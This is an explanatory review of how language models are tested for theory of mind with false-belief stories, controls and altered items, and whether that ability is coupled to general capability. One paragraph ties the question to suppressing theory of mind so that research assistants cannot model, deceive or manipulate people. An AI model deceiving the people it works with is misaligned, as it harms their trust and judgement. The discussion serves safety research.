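# Theory of mind in language models and its coupling to general capability

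## False-belief tests and what coupling means

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to an agent and to predict the agent's behaviour from them. Developmental psychologists have measured it in children since the early 1980s, mostly with short stories about a character who believes something false. Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models, and some models answer well. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of one set, about what a six-year-old manages. It is harder to determine whether engineers could remove this ability without damaging a model's other abilities.

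When applied to a language model, the term refers to measured performance and doesn't imply consciousness. Hu and colleagues point out that saying a model "has a theory of mind" can mean either that it gives the answers people give or that it reaches them by the computations people use. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal counts as recognising itself if it sees a red dot on its reflection and reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever a red dot comes into view, and it would pass the test without recognising anything. A model could likewise pass a test of belief reasoning without reasoning about beliefs, so the test's validity depends a good deal on how researchers write the stories.

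### Two stories and their controls

In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she did not see the move. Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer task. It is one kind of false-belief task, in which a story about a character whose belief differs from reality is followed by a question about what the character believes or will do. In the matching true-belief control, Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box.

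An unexpected-contents task relies on a misleading label instead. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) discusses a version that the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave to language models. A bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it. She reads the label, so she believes that the bag holds chocolate. In a true-belief control, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before the model is asked what she believes, so the correct answer is popcorn.

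The controls matter because a reader can get the false-belief versions right for bad reasons. Three ways of answering give these results:

| Way of answering | Sally away | Sally watches | Sam reads only the label | Sam looks inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what the character knows | basket (right) | box (right) | chocolate (right) | popcorn (right) |
| Name the true state of affairs | box (wrong) | box (right) | popcorn (wrong) | popcorn (right) |
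| Name the old place or the label | basket (right) | basket (wrong) | chocolate (right) | chocolate (wrong) |

The false-belief story alone catches a reader who always reports the truth. The control is needed to catch one who always names the first location or repeats the label. It also catches a reader who assumes that characters in such stories are always mistaken, a concern about false-belief tasks that *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) takes from the psychological literature. But a control that only corrects the label, so that a bag of popcorn is labeled "popcorn", would catch the reader who assumes error and miss the one who copies labels.

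Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, explains how a control affects the interpretation of false-belief scores. If every child in a group passes the false-belief story but fails the control by pointing to the empty location, the perfect score on the story is worthless. If only half the children pass the story but all of them pass the control, the lower score is better evidence, because the children who passed the story must have taken account of what Sally had seen.

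Children can answer a false-belief question correctly without reasoning about belief. In one experiment that Leslie describes, Sally keeps a bag of material in each of two drawers. Ann accidentally swaps the bags, and Sally, unaware of the swap, calls from the next room for the bag in the red drawer. Half of the three-year-olds picked the bag Sally really wanted, which was now in the other drawer, so they seemed to understand her false belief. When Leslie and a colleague reran the task with Sally watching the swap, children picked the bag in the other drawer just as often, although Sally now wanted the one in the red drawer. The swap had confused them, and their answers did not depend on what Sally believed.

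A reader could still pass both versions of the Sally story with no notion of belief, by learning to answer with the old place when Sally "goes out" and the new place when she "watches." To catch this shortcut, researchers use altered stories, in which a small change to a known test story either reverses the right answer or should leave it unchanged.

All of these questions concern first-order beliefs, which are a character's beliefs about the world. A second-order question asks what one character believes about another's belief. Suppose Sally sees Anne move the marble by peeping through the window, and Anne does not notice her. Sally will look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket. Second-order questions are harder, but they may not require a deeper grasp of minds. *What Do Executive Factors Contribute to the Failure on False Belief Tasks* (Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill, 1999)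 suggests that the extra difficulty may lie in holding one statement inside another in working memory. It cites an experiment in which autistic participants who passed first-order tasks also passed second-order ones once the experimenters had reduced that memory load.

### What the tests showed in children

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to themselves and others. Wimmer and Perner published the first unexpected-transfer task in 1983 and tested it on children between three and nine. Typical children begin to pass at around four, while younger ones point to where the object really is.

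Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the task into the Sally and Anne story and used it to ask whether theory of mind can be impaired on its own. They tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typical preschoolers. The autistic group had the highest average mental age. Every child correctly answered a reality question (where is the marble really?) and a memory question (where was it in the beginning?). On the belief question, 23 of the 27 typical children and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both. On the second trial the experimenter put the marble in his pocket, a third location, and the children who failed pointed there. This suggests they were answering from the marble's real position, not guessing or avoiding one of the containers.

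The belief question may still be harder in some general way, since it requires a child to hold two situations in mind and resist naming the one in front of them. In 1990 Zaitchik introduced a control for this, the false-photograph task. In Saxe's (2008) retelling, which uses the same characters as the belief story, Sally puts a ball in a basket and takes a Polaroid of it. Anne then moves the ball to a box. Before anyone looks at the picture, the experimenter asks where the ball will be in it. The sequence of events matches that story, but a photograph replaces Sally's belief.

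Typical three-year-olds fail both tasks. In two early studies, autistic children failed the belief task but passed the photograph task. Leslie took this as evidence for a specialised mechanism for reasoning about mental states, which could be impaired without affecting other processing. On his account, a typical three-year-old has this mechanism but lacks the general ability to suppress the obvious answer, while an autistic child has that general ability but an impaired mechanism. If he is right, theory of mind is separable from general reasoning in humans, at least during development.

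Later work weakened the inference considerably. Russell and colleagues argued that the photograph task puts too little pressure on a child to name the present scene, so they made a harder version in which the camera photographed an empty backdrop and a doll appeared in front of it while the picture developed. Of 25 autistic children, 22 passed the standard photograph task, but only 10 passed the harder one, the same number as passed the belief task. This supports the view that general control of attention and response explains much of the failure, but the evidence is not clean. Nine of the 15 children who failed the harder task had also forgotten where the doll was when the camera clicked, and the children who passed it were not reliably the same ones who passed the belief task.

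Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, challenged the match between the false-photograph and false-belief tasks. An old photograph accurately records the moment it was taken, whereas Sally's belief is about the present and is wrong. A signpost pointing the wrong way is a closer parallel, and performance on a false-sign task is closely related to performance on false-belief tasks.

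Bowler, Briskman and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding the Mind or Predicting Signal-Dependent Action?*, built a mechanical version of the Sally story. A driverless model train carries goods to an aeroplane that lands on a yellow or a blue pad. A signal light normally shows the colour of the correct pad, and the train follows the light. In the test, the plane lands on blue but the light shows yellow, and children predict where the train will go. Those who passed the Sally story tended to say the train would follow the light, and those who failed it tended to say the train would go to the plane. This was true of autistic children, typical children and children with intellectual disabilities. Among 67 children, verbal mental age alone correctly classified 60% as passing or failing the Sally story. Adding their answer about the train raised that to 85%.

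The human evidence therefore supports only the claim that children can follow objects and remember a story yet still fail to predict what a mistaken person will do. Researchers still dispute whether these children lack something specific to minds or something broader about agents that act on wrong information. The same dispute applies when researchers use the false-photograph task with language models.

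### The parts of a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, from all the text before it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier in the text. For example, if "baseball" has already appeared, this step can remove information about the animal from the numbers for "bat". Several units called attention heads carry out the step in parallel, and each can pick up a different kind of connection between words.

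Parameters are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts, and they stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they change with every story. Much of the research on where a model handles beliefs consists of reading activations, or changing them to see whether the model's answer changes.

Developers also produce models in stages. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, often using human ratings of its answers. A reasoning model has learned to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. Comparing these versions helps show at which stage an ability appears or improves.

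### Three senses of coupling

Researchers who ask whether theory of mind is coupled to general capability (performance on other tasks, such as grammar, mathematics or factual questions) can mean three things.

In its weakest sense, coupling means that the scores rise together. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The models' average scores on the two correlated at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The square of that figure is 0.46, so differences in one score account for a little under half of the variation in the other. Pragmatics is closely related to theory of mind, and is not a measure of general capability.

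Coupling can also mean that the two abilities use the same components inside the model. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this functional integration and contrast it with functional specialisation, in which the two abilities use different components. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree. One way to look for specialised components is to compare the model's activations on false-belief and false-photograph stories, a method from brain imaging.

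In the strongest sense of coupling, removing one ability makes the other worse. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means switching off part of a model, for instance by setting it to zero, and measuring which scores drop. They can also train the model further to lower one score on purpose, then check whether the other falls.

If the scores for two abilities rise together across models, it does not follow that damaging one ability would damage the other. Larger models trained on more text get better at nearly everything, so their scores in chemistry and French grammar would rise together even if no component served both. Bowler and colleagues faced the same problem with the train and the Sally story, and listed the possibilities: the first ability produces the second, the second produces the first, or something else produces both. A correlation also compares different models,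 while an ablation changes a single model, so two abilities could improve together across fifty models even if either could be damaged without the other in each of them.

When two abilities share components, damage to one is more likely to harm the other, but it doesn't have to. Other parts of the model may take over the work, or the shared part may matter much more for one task than for the other. Dependence can also run in only one direction. To say where Sally will look, a model has to track where the marble was and where it went. This is entity tracking, which involves no mental states, and a model that lost it would fail the belief question too. Losing the step from "Sally did not see the move" to "Sally thinks it is in the basket" need not harm entity tracking at all. The autistic children who failed the Sally-Anne test showed this second pattern, as they answered every reality and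 memory question correctly. But those children had developed that way, and a finished model from which engineers cut a component might behave quite differently from one that never acquired the ability.

Coupling is of practical interest because of proposals to build AI research assistants that are good at research but poor at modelling and manipulating people. Keller and Eisenmann note that deliberate deception requires some grasp of the fact that others can hold false beliefs, so an assistant without that grasp might be safer to work with. To build one that still does good research, developers would need selective suppression, in which theory-of-mind scores fall while other measured abilities stay nearly unchanged. This could make the assistant considerably less useful, since Hu and colleagues list working out what a speaker refers to, understanding non-literal language and cooperating with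 others among the human activities that draw on theory of mind. A research assistant needs at least some of these to make sense of a vague request, or to notice that a colleague is working from last week's data.

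## Test scores and the claim that the ability emerged with scale

In 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, did little better than chance on questions about what characters believed. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested three sizes of GPT-3 on ToMi, a set of program-generated stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test, with random characters, objects and places. Each question has two possible answers, the object's first location and its last, so guessing earns about 50%. The largest version got at most 60% of the belief questions right but 90 to 100% of the factual questions about the same kind of story, so it could follow the objects but not what the characters knew about them.

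The researchers put up to 24 solved examples before each question, but adding more than four barely helped. With four examples, the model seemed to default to naming the object's latest location, which is correct only in the true-belief stories.

They also used SocialIQa, a set of 1,954 questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. GPT-3 answered 55% of these three-option questions correctly, more than 30 percentage points below people. It often confused one person with another. For example, one item says that Aubrey was making extra money by babysitting Tracy's kids, and asks what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which fits Aubrey better than Tracy.

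The largest GPT-3 model did only slightly better than the smaller ones on both tests. Sap and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was probably not the most effective way to give them social understanding.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

A few months later Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported nearly the opposite. He gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. Three successive versions of GPT-3 (davinci-001, davinci-002 and davinci-003) solved about 40%, 70% and 90%, and he compared their performance with that of children aged three and a half, six and seven. GPT-4 solved 95%.

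These early tasks had no true-belief controls. Each paired a false-belief story with a reversed copy in which the two places or the two contents were swapped, so a model that always repeated the label or the old location could get full marks. After criticism from reviewers, Kosinski rewrote the stories, added controls, and dropped "emerged" from the title. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

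Each revised task has eight stories. In one task, the first story is the false-belief story, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. The next three are controls. In one, Sam looks inside the bag; in another, the label is correct; and in the third, a cousin phones to tell Sam what the bag really holds and she believes him. The other four are the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. After each story, the model completes two sentences. One tests whether it understands what is in the bag, and the other, in which Sam tells a friend what she has found, tests what it expects her to believe. A model solves the task only if it completes both sentences correctly for all eight stories, or 16 completions in total.

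Kosinski gave the 40 tasks to 11 models. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20% each, and davinci-002 solved 5%. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved none. GPT-4 did better on unexpected contents tasks (90%) than on unexpected transfer tasks (60%).

Kosinski used a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies of children to match GPT-4's score of 75% to that of six-year-olds. He notes that his scoring was stricter than was typical in those studies, so the ages are only a rough guide.

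### What "emerged" meant

Kosinski used "emerged" to mean that nobody had set out to build the ability. The text that a model learns to predict is full of people's desires, suspicions and mistakes. A model will handle a sentence like "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy" better if it can distinguish the three people's states of mind. Kosinski hypothesized that belief tracking is a by-product of improving language skill and appears as models grow larger and more sophisticated.

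The by-product part of the claim is plausible but hard to check. Kosinski accepts that the models had probably met false-belief stories in training. He argues that the ability would arise from learning from such stories, much as it seems to in children. He rules out deliberate engineering, but OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained GPT-4 for outsiders to confirm that.

The evidence on size is weaker. By the outside estimate that Kosinski uses, davinci-002, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 all have 175 billion parameters, yet they solved 5%, 20% and 20% of the tasks. The rise from 5% to 20% must have come from something other than size, most likely a change in training. GPT-4 did far better, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size. The small models that solved nothing were also among the oldest, so his sample can't separate the effect of size from the effect of release date. Separating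 them takes regressions on many models of known size.

Kosinski also reports that scores on the two types of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, and suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. But several models scored zero on both types, which pushes the correlation up, and better general reading comprehension would also raise both scores.

### How the scoring rule changes the curve

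Requiring a model to get all eight stories right makes its improvement look more sudden. If a model gets each story right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the whole task with probability *p*⁸. A success rate of 0.70 per story gives 0.06 for the task, 0.90 gives 0.43, and 0.95 gives 0.66. On a chart of solved tasks, a model that gets 70% of stories right looks almost incapable, and steady improvement from there looks sudden.

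The same formula can turn Kosinski's published scores back into a rate per story:

| Model | Solved, March 2023 version | Solved, revised version | Rate per story implied by the revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 70% | 5% | 69% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% | 96% |

The revised scores rise by 15 points and then by 55, but the implied rates per story rise in two similar steps of 13 to 15 points. In the March version, where a task had only two stories, most of the improvement came before GPT-4. Kosinski called the progress gradual, and these figures give little reason to think that the ability appeared suddenly.

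The formula could also explain the drop in scores that Kosinski attributes to the controls. On his rewritten stories, davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks without controls and 20% with them. He takes this drop as a sign that the controls stopped older models from succeeding through superficial language patterns. But a task with controls has eight stories, or four pairs. If the pairs were independent, a model that handled the controls exactly as well as the false-belief stories would still have fallen from 60% to about 13% (0.60⁴).

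In practice, the stories are not independent. A model that repeats the label whenever the question is about a belief will always pass the false-belief and correct-label stories and fail the other two, so it gets half the stories right but solves no tasks. Kosinski's main chart shows only whole tasks, so a zero could reflect either a consistent shortcut like this or confusion. The strict rule is more useful for interpreting a high score, because no model could solve 75% of the tasks by repeating labels or assuming that characters are always wrong.

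### Comparisons with children and adults

Kosinski took his figures for children from older research. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, instead gave the same tests to 11 models and to 73 children aged seven to ten. The younger children did first- and second-order Sally and Anne stories and the Strange Stories, in which a character might tell a white lie or speak sarcastically. The older ones answered questions about beliefs nested several levels deep. For each story in the younger group's tests, the researchers also gave the models a lightly reworded version and a completely new one.

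Averaged over all the tests, none of the four base models reached the children's level. Only large instruction-tuned models did, with GPT-4 well ahead. One of the base models, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3.5 is estimated to have, so size alone was not enough here either. On second-order questions about completely new stories, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored substantially below the children.

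The children's scores were also a low bar. The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order story, which most children can pass at four, and 0.225 on the second-order one. They had to read the story on a screen, type their answers and explain them, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. A model may therefore outscore them partly because the test also measures typing and writing.

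Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, used a wider range of tests and compared the models with 250 adults. They ran each test 15 times on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. The adults and all three models scored at or near the maximum on false-belief stories. GPT-4 beat the adults on irony, hints and the Strange Stories.

The exception was the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house when Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not give enough information, and it scored below people. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, scored almost perfectly.

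In a follow-up, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. They then wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted with the version, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the remark suggested knowledge or neither, so its earlier near-perfect score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 had made the inference in the earlier test too, but its answers were too cautious to commit to it, so its low score hid the ability.

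Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested more deeply nested beliefs about beliefs. They count the reader's own state of mind as the first order, so "I think that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is second order. Their test has seven short stories, each with true-or-false statements from order two to order six, and factual statements of matching length as a control. They collected over 29,000 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement.

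Overall, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from people, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close behind. PaLM, which has the same 540 billion parameters as Flan-PaLM but no instruction tuning, did much worse. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, although versions of it scored 20% on Kosinski's tasks and at ceiling on the false-belief stories of Strachan and colleagues. Its results therefore depended heavily on the test and the scoring method.

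According to the abstract, GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, where it scored 92.9% against 82.1%. But this difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. People did significantly better than GPT-4 at the fifth order (98.2% against 82.1%). Each order has only 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four slightly different ways. To calculate the human score, they took the majority answer to each statement and marked it right or wrong, so if 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the human score would be 100%.

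### Models from 2025

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with games instead of stories. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while the employer, a computer program, chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so a good player has to anticipate how it will react.

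GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, which did not differ significantly from the human result. GPT-4.1 (18.5), DeepSeek (18.0) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (14.2) all did worse than people. When the researchers had these three predict the employer's move before choosing, their scores rose to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as people.

Only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse, yet both models earned more, so the gain in earnings isn't clear evidence of better mind-reading. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also earned more, so some of the gain may have come from being less repetitive.

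The researchers also used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponents reasoned at three depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to match the opponent and outperformed the human players.

The newest model in the studies by Sap, Kosinski, van Duijn, Strachan, Street, Sohail and their colleagues is GPT-5, released in August 2025. The newest one tested on the belief stories is GPT-4. Kosinski expected future models to outperform people decisively on such tasks, and they may well do so by now, but his figures from 2023 can't confirm it.

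### Familiar stories and borrowed tests

Strachan and colleagues took most of their items from published tests, and Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that models may have seen those items in their training data. Strachan and colleagues had anticipated this and written new items with the same logic, and the models did almost as well on the new false-belief items. Keller and Eisenmann also cite a 2024 study with an entirely new test, in which GPT-4 scored about 10 points below people on every task.

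New wording only rules out memory of particular sentences. A model could still have learned the outline of the story, in which someone leaves, an object moves, and the person comes back and looks in the wrong place. Kosinski argues that a memorised outline would not be enough to pass the controls and reversals. An outline combined with a few learned cue words still might be. Altered stories such as Ullman's test this more directly. GPT models did badly when Strachan and colleagues tried similar ones, though their human participants also failed half of them.

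A research assistant wrote Kosinski's stories in August 2021, before the cut-off for GPT-4's training data, and nobody had published them. They are now online, so later models may have trained on them, which would make a high score harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues add that companies can keep updating their closed models on new test items, which raises the scores without changing how the models work. Street and colleagues therefore left their stories out of their paper and share them only on request.

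A theory of mind test can be valid for children and not for language models, so even a clean score leaves open what the test measures in a machine. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that psychologists trust these tests because decades of research have linked people's scores to a range of real-life social abilities. When they wrote, nobody had yet established such links for language models. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, citing Kosinski and Ullman, that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and researchers must rethink or perhaps discard the tests. This choice seems too stark because it assumes that a test valid for children is also valid for models.

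Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model, unlike a young child, may have no point of view of its own to set aside. If so, the Sally story is easier for the model, and passing is weaker evidence of theory of mind. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend building the case gradually by ruling out simpler explanations, as researchers do with animals. They say Kosinski's controls exclude some simple rules of thumb, and ask for further controls to test whether a model has merely learned which words tend to go together.

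## What happens when the stories are altered

Pang and colleagues raised the possibility that a model has only learned which words tend to go together. Such a model should keep giving the usual answer to a familiar story even when a small change makes that answer wrong.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman tried such changes in 2023, soon after Kosinski's first results. For *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, he made four small changes to each of two Kosinski stories. He gave the altered stories to GPT-3.5, which had done best in the version of Kosinski's study then available.

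In one change, Ullman made the bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" transparent and removed the statement that Sam can't see inside. She can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't matter. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. When completing a sentence about what she loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag, it favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%.

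In another version, Sam cannot read, so she learns nothing from the label, yet the model assigned a 98% probability to her believing it. This item is less clear-cut, because Sam also has no reason to believe the contents are popcorn, and the model had to complete the sentence with something.

A change to the second story gives a clearer test. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. The usual question is where John thinks the cat is. Ullman instead asked where Mark thinks it is. Mark had moved the cat himself, but GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket.

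The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to answering with the label or the old place. That answer is right in the two original stories and wrong, or at least unsupported, in the altered ones.

| Story | What the character believes or thinks | What Sam loves eating, or where the character will look |
|---|---|---|
| Bag, original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
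| A trusted friend has told Sam the truth | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled and labeled the bag herself | 87% | 63% |
| Cat, original | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark | 99% | 54% |

The alterations hardly change the belief column, but some of them change the other column. Making the container transparent cut "chocolate" from 82% to 36%, and asking about Mark cut "basket" from 98% to 54%. So the alterations did affect the model's output, but not enough when the sentence contained "believes" or "thinks". Those words alone may have prompted the standard answer.

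Ullman first reported that the model completed both sentences with "chocolate" when the bag was transparent. He later traced the second result to an accidental double space in the prompt. An extra space does not affect what Sam can see, so the mistake supports his claim that the model is brittle. It also shows that a result from a single wording proves little in either direction.

He argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should credit it with 99% success at multiplying, because it has probably memorised the small products. This is a good argument against the claim that the model has a general, reliable procedure. It is a weaker argument that the model lacks the ability, since plenty of people who know long multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

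Shapira and colleagues later found the same weakness across a wide set of theory of mind tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), which Hu and colleagues cite. Models failed on adversarial examples, which are items written to expose shortcuts. Shapira and colleagues concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the models' apparent ability. The paper is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

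### Physical knowledge and human error

One reply is that the transparent bag tests the wrong thing. Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models learn about the world only through text and have never seen a transparent bag. A model might reason well about beliefs and still fail to work out that Sam can see the popcorn. Ullman acknowledges that the errors could reflect poor understanding of the scene or of words like "in" and "on".

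The reply covers at most three of his eight alterations. GPT-3.5 also failed to infer that Mark knows where he put the cat and that Sam believes a friend she trusts, neither of which requires knowledge of plastic or glass.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two kinds of error. It describes a story's events in a formal planning language that specifies the objects, the actions and their effects, so the state of the world can be verified at each step. If a model still answers wrongly when the states are verified, the error is stronger evidence of a failure in belief reasoning.

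Another reply is that people also make mistakes on altered items. Ullman did not test any people, and the people Strachan and colleagues tested failed half of the similar stories they were given. Ullman's cat stories keep the original's closing statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even when he can now see the cat or has heard about the move by phone. A hurried reader could take that statement as a hint that John is mistaken. Without human scores on the same items, it is hard to tell how much of a model's failure is specific to models.

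Kosinski's revised tasks address part of the criticism. The cousin's phone call provides testimony much as Ullman's trusted friend does, and GPT-4 still solved most of the unexpected-contents tasks, so by then this kind of testimony rarely misled the best model. But his controls don't include a transparent bag or a question about the character who moved the object.

### Ten kinds of alteration

Ullman's eight stories were too few to show which changes lower performance the most. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote a larger set by hand for *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They began with seven new false-belief scenarios and altered each in up to ten ways, five of them taken from Ullman. With Kosinski-style controls and swapped answers, the set contains 1,088 questions.

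They tested six open models with 33 to 132 billion parameters. Each model answered every question twice, once giving only its answer and once first writing down what the character believed after each sentence of the story. The second method is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions answered correctly, first averaged over the six models and then for Llama 3 70B, the best of them.

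| Change to the story | All six, answer only | All six, with steps | Llama 3, answer only | Llama 3, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| A preposition changes, such as "in" to "on" | 32.9 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| The character cannot interpret the label | 35.4 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| The character filled or labeled the container | 45.9 | 50.4 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
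| The question is about another character | 71.5 | 77.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| The object changes state by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| The story has irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The character infers from a past pattern | 50.8 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 91.7 |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1 | 61.1 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| The character infers from someone's feelings | 37.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 57.1 |

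Nickel and colleagues report a steep drop for every model when the models wrote out their steps. When they answered directly, Vicuna and Yi, two of the weaker models, were already below 50% on the unaltered stories and did no worse on the full set.

Changes that require spatial reasoning were among the hardest for the models, as we would expect if the physical-knowledge reply were right. But the models did about as badly when the character couldn't interpret the label, which has little to do with space. Llama 3 had little trouble with the question about another character, which GPT-3.5 had answered confidently but wrongly.

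Writing out the steps helped most with the trickster, where the average rose by 25 points, but it lowered the average for four of the ten alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a crucial early detail, such as the fact that the character can't read, loses influence as more intermediate steps follow it. Writing out the steps also lowered scores on many of the control questions, including some about where things really were, so the problem is not limited to questions about beliefs.

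Llama 3 never did worse with the written steps than without them, and it improved on six of the ten alterations. All of the harm came from the other five models. This suggests that the harm from writing out steps may depend on how well a model can carry out the steps. Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't control the form of the written steps. Such models appear to handle altered stories better, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), though they sometimes note in their reasoning that a story is a classic false-belief test.

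These percentages are based on very few questions. Every score for a single model fits a count out of 14 or fewer (92.9% is 13 of 14, and 37.5% is 3 of 8), so one answer can move a score by seven points or more. The paper rates Llama 3 and DBRX as having "limited" robustness, defined as scoring above 50% on at least five of the ten alterations. With so few questions, a model guessing between two answers would meet that standard about a third of the time. The averages across models are more reliable than any single score.

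Nickel and colleagues also checked whether the written steps affected the answers. Correct steps correlated with correct answers, with coefficients from 0.31 to 0.58 depending on the model. They take this to mean that most of the models relied on their steps. But part of the correlation comes from the scoring, because a chain of steps counted as correct only if it ended on the right belief.

Some of the altered stories also require much more than belief reasoning. In one, Esther shakes a gift box and can tell it holds small pieces, perhaps chocolate truffles or licorice. The card is from her parents, who are sure she will like the present. She once told them she loves truffles and dislikes licorice. The box holds licorice, but the reader must work out that she expects truffles. Hu and colleagues warn that adversarial items can shift a test away from theory of mind and towards general reasoning,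 and this story is a fair example. Nickel and colleagues have no human scores for the altered stories and say such scores are needed.

### The same reasoning in a different setting

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, changed far more than a few words. They hold that theory of mind is literally a theory, a model of how mental states cause behaviour. They say such a model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract enough to carry over from one setting to another; and consistent, so that predicting an action from a mental state agrees with inferring the mental state from the action. It need not be the model people use.

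The researchers tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o in two invented settings. In the first, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, and asked it to predict which one he would open. They ran all 243 combinations and compared the results with simple rule-based models. One weighed beliefs, desires and walking distance, as people are thought to, and the rest ignored at least one of the three.

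GPT-4o agreed best with the full model. The test was easy because the full model chooses the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o also agreed with the full model more than with a rule that always chooses the box. Muchovej and colleagues accept this as a sign of coherence.

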